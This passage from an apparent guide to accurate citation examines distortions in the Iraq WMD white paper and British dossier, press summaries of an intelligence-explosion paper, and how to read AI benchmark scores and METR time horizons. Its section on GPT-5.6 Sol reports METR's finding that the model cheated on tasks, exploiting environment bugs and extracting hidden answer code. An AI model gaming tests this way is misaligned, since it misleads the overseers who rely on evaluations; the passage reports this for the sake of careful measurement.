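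The words about the US homeland in the table's last row were added. A committee aide told reporters that when the Senate panel asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and Stu Cohen, who oversaw the Estimate, neither knew who had inserted them. The Carnegie Endowment lists a second sentence with added material, about the threat from Iraqi drones.

Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". Most did, but the Carnegie Endowment also lists omissions that arguably made the white paper less alarming. The white paper left out the judgement that Iraq had "probably" developed genetically engineered biological agents. It also left out secret reporting that showed Iraq buying enough chemicals and equipment for limited production of chemical weapons hidden inside its legitimate industry,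 and the fact that most agencies dated the revival of the nuclear programme to about December 1998. Some of these cuts may have protected secret sources. Together, the cuts make it harder to argue that someone removed from the Estimate only what weakened the case for war.

The white paper's history also complicates the comparison. Officials began drafting it in May 2002 at the National Security Council's request, and later merged it with declassified parts of the Estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a draft from July, two months before senators asked for an Estimate. So some of the white paper's blunter sentences may be older than the careful ones in the Estimate that they seem to shorten. After a year of investigation, the committee's staff could not fully explain how the differences had arisen.

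The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) has a section on the white paper. The Los Angeles Times quotes the committee as concluding that by eliminating the caveats, the intelligence agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which could not read the classified text. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the committee found no evidence that administration officials had tried to pressure analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. That finding concerns how analysts reached their judgements, so it does not contradict the criticism of how the white paper presented them. The committee left officials' own speeches to a separate audit, which it published in 2008.

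The people who exposed these changes also shortened their quotations. The Carnegie Endowment quotes the white paper to show that it was "unequivocal" about chemical weapons, but ends the sentence at "chemical warfare agents" and omits "probably including mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX". The "probably" applies only to which agents Iraq was making, so the criticism stands, but on that point the white paper was more cautious than the Estimate. The Los Angeles Times quotes the Estimate's "at least 100 metric tons" in the body of its article without "possibly as much as 500", which makes the white paper's "few hundred" look like a bigger exaggeration than it was. A box at the end of the article has the whole sentence.

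### The British dossier and the 45-minute claim

On 24 September 2002, the British government published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, soon known as the September dossier. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which consists of the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the departments that use their work. In the foreword, Tony Blair wrote that Saddam Hussein's military planning allowed some of his weapons "to be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them".

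The intelligence behind the 45-minute claim concerned battlefield munitions, which troops could bring up from nearby stores. The dossier did not explain that, and some newspapers took the claim to mean missiles. The Sun reported that Britons in Cyprus were 45 minutes from "doom". Being ready in 45 minutes does not mean a weapon can reach Cyprus, and readers could not judge its range without knowing which weapon Blair meant.

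A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, later compared the dossier with the classified assessments. Its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) should not have included the 45-minute claim without stating what it was believed to refer to. The review also found that the dossier's judgements went to "(although not beyond) the outer limits" of the available intelligence, and that the dossier did not convey clearly enough the JIC's warnings about the limits of that intelligence. It found no deliberate attempt to mislead.

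These findings are easy to misrepresent in either direction. A critic who quotes "the outer limits" without the words in brackets suggests that the government went further than the evidence allowed, while a defender who mentions only the absence of deliberate deception leaves out the Butler Review's criticism of the dossier.

John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee and took charge of drafting the dossier, explained that the drafters had treated its executive summary as the equivalent of Key Judgements, the short conclusions that come before the discussion of the evidence in the committee's assessments. This format can work for ministers and officials who read such assessments regularly and know where to look for the doubts. Most readers of the dossier had never seen one, and according to the Butler Review, the warnings were not clear enough in the rest of the dossier either.

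The committee's assessments later included a box on the strength of the intelligence, so that someone who reads only the first page still sees how much evidence there is. But a box is also easy to cut, and the American Estimate's similar box was left out of the public version.

Sir John Chilcot's *Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) concluded that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's capabilities with a certainty that was not justified. It also pointed out that assessing evidence and arguing a case are different tasks and produce different documents. Someone arguing for a policy has a reason to leave out the conflicting evidence that an assessor has to keep, even if every remaining sentence is defensible. This may explain how the government's dossier could stay within the limits of the intelligence, as the Butler Review found, and still sound far too certain.

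### How the press reported a paper on an "intelligence explosion"

Some reporters made similar changes, though with far less at stake, when they summarised *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) on 28 September 2026. The paper examines what would happen if AI systems took over the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

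In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, an article for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) reports Chan and colleagues as saying that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues write that automation "could" trigger one, and their title is a question. Later in the article, Olson reports that they consider an explosion far from certain, which contradicts his earlier sentence and is much closer to the paper.

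"Far from certain" is Olson's paraphrase, and he does not put it in quotation marks. The preprint's phrase is "much uncertainty". Anyone quoting the paper should take the words from the paper itself and note which edition they used, because the Cambridge University programme that published it has its own copy on its website and the wording may differ.

Two news stories changed how the paper's forecast was qualified. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest that AI R&D projects lasting months will be automated by mid-2028. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, keeps "some tentative extrapolations" but softens "will" to "could". *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, attributes the date to projections cited in the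 study but does not mention that they are tentative.

The Korean news site inews24 changed more. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, Jeong (정, 2026) attributed to the researchers the view that such projects could mostly be automated within two years. "Within two years" is a fair paraphrase of mid-2028 in September 2026. But the article presents the extrapolations as the researchers' own view and adds "mostly". That word may come from the different and vaguer forecast in the paper's abstract, that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D work "within a few years".

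A note at the end of the paper explains the date. The time horizon of AI systems, as METR measures it, has doubled about every three months since 2024, and by mid-2028 the same trend would bring it to several months. The date depends on extending that trend by nearly two years, and the word "tentative" signals this.

Exame also reports that the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably nearing the turning point. This matches the paper well, including the "probably". Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from automation have not reached the necessary threshold, and that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite another paper for this, so a reader can also compare the claim with that paper's wording.

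That paper is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point rise in AI capabilities, on an index built from test scores, made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%. They conclude that the feedback is too weak now but appears to be strengthening, and stress the "vast uncertainty" in the data and the model. "Likely approaching" is a reasonable summary, though slightly firmer than the original. These figures come from the September version of the paper, but Chan and colleagues cite a July version, whose wording may have been closer to theirs.

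The two papers also use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. For Cunningham and colleagues, it means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Their 15% threshold is for a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues explain in a note that this acceleration is necessary for an explosion as they define it. A writer who reported that economists had found an intelligence explosion to be near would have confused these three concepts.

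Exame's most serious change to the claim is leaving out a condition. The magazine reports that, if nothing gets in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster in about a year and a half, which a reader would naturally count from today. Chan and colleagues count from the day AI has taken over all AI R&D, which has not happened. Under their central estimates, the quality of AI software would first double 4.5 months after that day, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months and make progress more than ten times as fast as at the start.

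The doublings get shorter only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If r is below 1, progress fades. The central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the main text describes the uncertainty as substantial. The 90% intervals, which appear in another note, extend well below 1 for two of the three subfields, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates are therefore consistent with progress slowing down after full automation. None of the four news stories gives these intervals.

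Axios, The Next Web and Exame all report that once AI reaches expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The paper adds that this assumes the expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Its estimate divides OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model produces on a researcher's day of work. That gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a factor of ten either way. If an expert-level system cost 100 times as much to run, the range would fall to between 20,000 and 2 million, and the claim of "millions" would no longer be justified.

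Exame's opening paragraphs also wrongly describe the authors as 22 people from companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper lists only four of the 22 with such a company, and one of those four also holds a university post. The Next Web notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so writing "OpenAI and Anthropic warn" would also be wrong.

### Which omissions change the meaning

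A journalist could object that every summary would fail such a strict comparison, since every summary leaves something out. Most omissions do no harm. If a writer shortens "mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX" to "chemical weapons", nobody who relies on the shorter version will be misled.

A shortened claim changes the source's meaning if everything in the source could be true while the claim is false. The agencies could judge that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes and be mistaken, so dropping "we judge" changes the meaning. Extrapolations could point to mid-2028 and people could still be running those research projects in 2030, so dropping "some tentative extrapolations" does too. So does leaving out the hospital setting when citing the 1980 letter on opioids. Additions such as Jeong's "mostly" and the white paper's "homeland" fail the same test, since the source could be true while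 the claims containing those words are false.

Some omissions pass this test and still mislead. "Most analysts" did support the disputed findings on Iraq, and the claim that some weapons could be ready in 45 minutes fairly reported the intelligence. In such cases, checkers can also ask whether learning what the writer left out would be likely to change the reader's decision. A member of parliament might well have thought differently about the threat to British bases in Cyprus after learning that the 45 minutes applied to battlefield munitions. The answer depends on who is reading and what they have to decide, so careful checkers will sometimes disagree, but they can record the missing words next to the claim so that others can judge.

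Lack of space is seldom a good excuse. Stan reported the mid-2028 forecast, with its "some tentative extrapolations", in a sentence of sixteen words.

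## Checking what a cited AI test score measures

A writer can copy a test score correctly and still mislead readers about what it means. In results published on the same day in September 2026, one AI model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of puzzles. Both scores are correct, but they differ because the testers changed how much the model could remember between moves. Readers need that detail to judge either score.

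### The facts behind a score

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know seven things about the test. One is the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test.

| Fact | Where to look | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version, including its reasoning setting | Column headings and footnotes of the score table; the system card | Don't assume it is the version on sale |
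| Task set and its version | The label next to the benchmark's name; the maintainers' release notes | Give the date of the test and don't compare the score with others |
| Harness | Footnotes; the methods section; the testers' published code | Don't use the score to rank models |
| Number of attempts at each task | The methods section or an appendix | Don't assume there was only one |
| Scoring rule | The paper or web page that introduced the benchmark | Write "scored", not "solved" or "completed" |
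| Uncertainty interval | Error bars on charts; brackets after the score | Estimate one from the number of tasks |
| Who ran the test | Footnotes; the leaderboard; the author list | Name whoever published the score, with "according to" |

Developers often put these facts in small print. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model with the two puzzle scores, has a note under its tables saying that each score is the best the model reached at any level of reasoning effort. Another note says that the column for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is for a slightly different version from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it was run without the safeguards that make the public product refuse such requests.

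The number of attempts can change a score just as much. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does from its compiled form alone, Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% and 68.7%, respectively. Comparing Astra's 99.2% with Sol's 55.9% would exaggerate the gap by at least a third.

If nobody gives an uncertainty interval, a reader can estimate one. For a score p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that solves 80% of 50 tasks has a margin of 11 percentage points either way, so it hasn't clearly beaten a model that solves 75%. The true margin is wider if many of the tasks resemble one another.

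### How METR works out a time horizon

METR's time horizon needs more explanation than most scores because its unit, hours, looks familiar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR turns the results into a time horizon in four steps.

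1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where there are no usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times (about eight in the original paper), and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
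3. METR compares the model's success rate with the human time, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a logistic curve. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Most of the task lengths at the top of the scale are estimates. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 of eight hours or more, but had measured how long humans took on only five of those 31.

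The horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so it isn't the longest task the model can do. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures, describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete, then explains the curve correctly a few lines later.

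On tasks as long as its horizon, a model's chance of success varies from task to task and is not always 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

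The policy brief about the five-hour model wrongly presented these human hours as the model's own working time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. The horizon measures task difficulty, so keeping a model working for longer doesn't raise it. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

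### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

Anyone who wants to hand work over to a model will usually need it to succeed more than half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log2 h − log2 t)))
```

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The difference log2 h − log2 t is how many times one must halve h to get t. When t equals h, the difference is 0 and p is 50%.

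At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1. On a logistic curve the odds equal e raised to the power b × (log2 h − log2 t), so taking the natural logarithm gives:

```
b × (log2 h − log2 t) = ln 4 = 1.386
log2 t = log2 h − 1.386/b
t = h × 2^(−1.386/b)
```

In a March technical post, METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms and calls the steepness β, which equals b divided by 0.693. Its formula for the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), gives the same result.

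On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, which is 3.42 halvings, so b is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4. Halving the task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. METR's March figures for Claude Opus 4.6, just under 12 hours at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply almost the same steepness.

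Calculating a model's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon requires knowing b, which differs between models. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Applying that ratio to Opus 4.5 would give an 80% horizon of 48 to 72 minutes, roughly two to three times the published figure.

The formula also produces numbers that nobody should cite. It puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about seven seconds, but fitting such a horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, according to a note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors. In the same note, which METR published nine months after the paper, the author also warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change in results at one end moves the whole curve.

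METR showed this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A small difference between two models' horizons is therefore poor evidence that one is more capable.

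### Limitations, misreadings and critics

Many people who have seen METR's chart of rising time horizons have never read how METR makes it. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used the chart to claim that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled human can do, while people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. The Star quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

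Many of the misreadings appear in the METR author's note. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The METR author still can't explain why, given that better-paid jobs should take people longer.

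The note also warns against assuming that a model with a four-hour horizon can take over any task shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where its mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that people can automate. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and scored by software, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. The author considers any speculation about a horizon of months or years "fraught".

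Some critics think the measure is too weak to use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many workers or threaten humanity. He mainly objects to how METR timed people doing the tasks. METR found most of these people through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that it had about three successful timings per task. It paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most of them gained by working slowly. If the human times are too long, the models look more capable than they are.

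METR partly concedes this point of Witkin's. It writes that its times likely overestimate how long an expert would take, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. In METR's own study, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix real issues in METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A careful citer therefore writes "a skilled person new to the project" rather than "an expert" or "a human".

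Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training, since solutions to about a third of the tasks in METR's largest collection were public. METR has since recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, which suggests that memorised answers did little to inflate them, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

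Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks, which supports another complaint, that a small number of tasks determine the result. *How to game the METR plot* makes this case about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not succeed at any task of two to four hours. That range had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR has since more than doubled its tasks of eight hours or more, but still names the choice of tasks as its main source of uncertainty.

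Witkin points out that METR's published intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human times. He thinks such errors are impossible to quantify properly with a sample like METR's. In its March post, METR acknowledges the omission and tries to quantify the errors. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that correcting for this noise might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

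METR's usual defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, even if all the human times were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon only about two years later. Witkin replies that the errors may differ between short and long tasks, which would make the trend wrong too. The METR author accepts in the note that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because it has so few measured times for long tasks.

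Witkin's criticisms are good reasons not to treat the hours as a measure of expert work. They don't show that the horizons are meaningless, because the overall pattern held when METR changed the tasks. On the enlarged suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the original interval.

Individual models' horizons changed more. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes on the original suite to 214 on the enlarged one, and Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 320, before a correction that March lowered recent models' figures. METR's example evidently uses the original suite when it gives GPT-5 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's documents can differ slightly even for the same suite. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives 2 hours 42 minutes, while the January table gives 173 minutes, or 2 hours 53 minutes. The difference is small compared with the report's interval of 75 to 350 minutes,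 but a checker who found the other number might suspect a misquotation.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three horizons from one test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules.

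| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because the long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the cheating attempts count as successes, the model does well even on the longest tasks, and the crossing point lies beyond them. In March 2026 the suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is about nine times as long as any task in it. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

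METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, including the 11.3 hours from the standard method. That method assumes that a model that cheated on a task could not have solved it honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. METR judged from other evidence, including scores that OpenAI shared with it, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR also calculated the 270-hour figure, so anyone who cites it as proof of a leap in ability is contradicting its source.

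Press reports of the test varied in accuracy. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts the scoring rule in the headline and explains that a time horizon is not a measure of continuous runtime. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also reports that METR found the numbers unreliable, but its full headline adds "more than any model before it". METR compared Sol only with public models that it had evaluated itself, using one particular harness, and noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

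An accurate citation could read:

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks. It estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if the model's cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

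A writer with room for only one sentence could leave out the numbers and report that METR could not measure Sol's time horizon reliably, because the result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

### GPT-6 Astra: two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

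ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from runs that differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. Effort changes the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter.

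Both scores measure how efficiently the model plays relative to a human baseline, as OpenAI explains in its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), so neither is the share of games the model finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is about whether people can finish them, so a writer who compares Astra's 62.7% with "100% for humans" is comparing different quantities.

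OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Its table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely and that TNW published it too. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's score is about 8 times Sol's, which is still a huge improvement but well below the 13 times calculated from OpenAI's table.

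OpenAI had good reason to know that the harness affected scores. In its July post, it reported that Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after it turned on the two settings that preserve reasoning and condense long conversations. Sol would probably have scored well above 7.8% in the September table if OpenAI had given it the same settings as Astra.

TNW's headline goes too far the other way. The harness can't fully explain the 99.9%, since Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same help. However, Sol's score was on the public games, not the ones ARC Prize used for Astra's headline scores.

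Both organisations have reasonable arguments for their choice of harness. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different developers under identical conditions, and believes that a future AI with human-level general abilities should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI objects that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning and sells them in products that keep it. The Standard score is therefore the one to cite when claiming that Astra is better than another developer's model, and the Provider Adapter score is the one to cite for claims about what customers can do with Astra.

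The claim that Astra plays as efficiently as humans also depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and does not mention the harness. He also refers to "our" human baseline, meaning ARC Prize's. OpenAI's Japanese version of the announcement translates this as a baseline that OpenAI set, which would lead readers to think the company chose the standard for judging its own model.

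ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, cites the result accurately in one sentence, which gives the 99.9% score with OpenAI's features, the 62.7% score with the default harness, and the cost of each run.

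### Scores that share a name but not a test

Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. This is a partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task the model completes. Another published OSWorld 2.0 score, 20.6%, counts only tasks completed in full. A model that did 70% of the work on each of ten tasks and finished none would score 70% under partial scoring and 0% under full completion. Most, and perhaps all, of the gap between 20.6% and 72.6% comes from the different scoring rules, so it would be misleading to present it as progress.

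The tasks may also differ. OpenAI used a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, and it notes that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for the OSWorld results in one of Anthropic's system cards.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, which issued a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems, down from 50. Astra's 97.6% is a score on the corrected version. An older model's score on the original set is partly based on problems that contain errors, so subtracting it from 97.6% doesn't measure how much AI has improved at mathematics. To measure that, Epoch would have to run the older model on the corrected problems.

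Writers should also be careful with the other scores in the same row of OpenAI's table. TNW reports that Fortune magazine compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A writer who cites such a table should save a copy and note the date and time.

Astra's score of 97.6% can't come from one attempt at each of 43 problems, because 42 correct answers would be 97.7% and 41 would be 95.3%. Forty correct out of 41 would be 97.6%, and a set of 41 also fits the original 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and the 73.2% for Opus 5, but not Sol's 83.0%. OpenAI may have left out two problems or averaged several runs. Its table labels the test "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" without the number of problems or attempts, so a writer can safely cite the score as OpenAI's figure for that version but shouldn't turn it into a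 count of problems solved.

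## Checking whether the evidence is still current

A writer can quote a test result accurately even when the result is too old to support the writer's claim. AI developers release new models every few months, and a careful study often takes longer than that to run, write up and publish. Readers therefore have to check how old the evidence is and whether anyone has since corrected it or repeated the work.

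### Four dates

A citation of an AI test involves four dates: when the testers ran it, when the model came out, when the report appeared, and when someone cites it. A citer who gives only the report's date makes the evidence look newer than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. A policy brief citing it in November 2026 would be relying on a nine-month-old paper about an experiment that ended fifteen months before the brief.

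| Date | Where to find it | In the laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | Abstract or methods section | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| Model came out | Developer's announcement | Mostly before the trial; participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August |
| Report appeared | First page; a preprint's list of versions; sometimes the web address | 18 February 2026 |
| Claim made | The citing document | November 2026, in this example |

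If a report doesn't date its tests, you can estimate the date from the list of models tested. The tests must have finished after the newest model on the list became available and before the report came out.

Web pages need more care because their owners can change them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which launched a benchmark of programming problems, is dated 13 August 2024 and has a note that OpenAI updated it on 24 February 2025. An archived copy shows what the page contained on a given day. Dates in secondhand accounts can also be wrong. OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, but Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* dates the announcement to 27 April. A reader who relied on Clauday would wrongly think that developers who published scores in March did so before the announcement.

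### Finding corrections and later studies

1. Open the source on its publisher's own site, not a saved copy, and look for a correction, a retraction notice or a newer version. Preprint servers list every version with its date.
2. Search for the title together with "correction", "erratum", "retraction" or "update". For journal articles, also search the Retraction Watch database.
3. Read the same organisation's latest posts on the subject.
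4. Use a scholarly search engine to list the works that cite the source, newest first, and look for any that repeat the measurement with newer models.
5. Write down the date of the search. "No newer study found" is also a claim that goes out of date.

Corrections and updates seldom reach as many people as the original finding. The Birchtree blogger remembered a METR result that had been "all over the place", but came across METR's February 2026 update only long afterwards (*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

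METR's time horizons show why the third step matters. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. A writer who now complains that METR has no task longer than 30 hours, which was true in March, should check the new suite first. The Newsroom America article also misdates a trend, saying the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, when the main trend in METR's 2025 paper was a doubling about every seven.

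### The trial of laboratory novices

Hong and colleagues' study had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

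The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

So few people finished that the trial was much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, meaning a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

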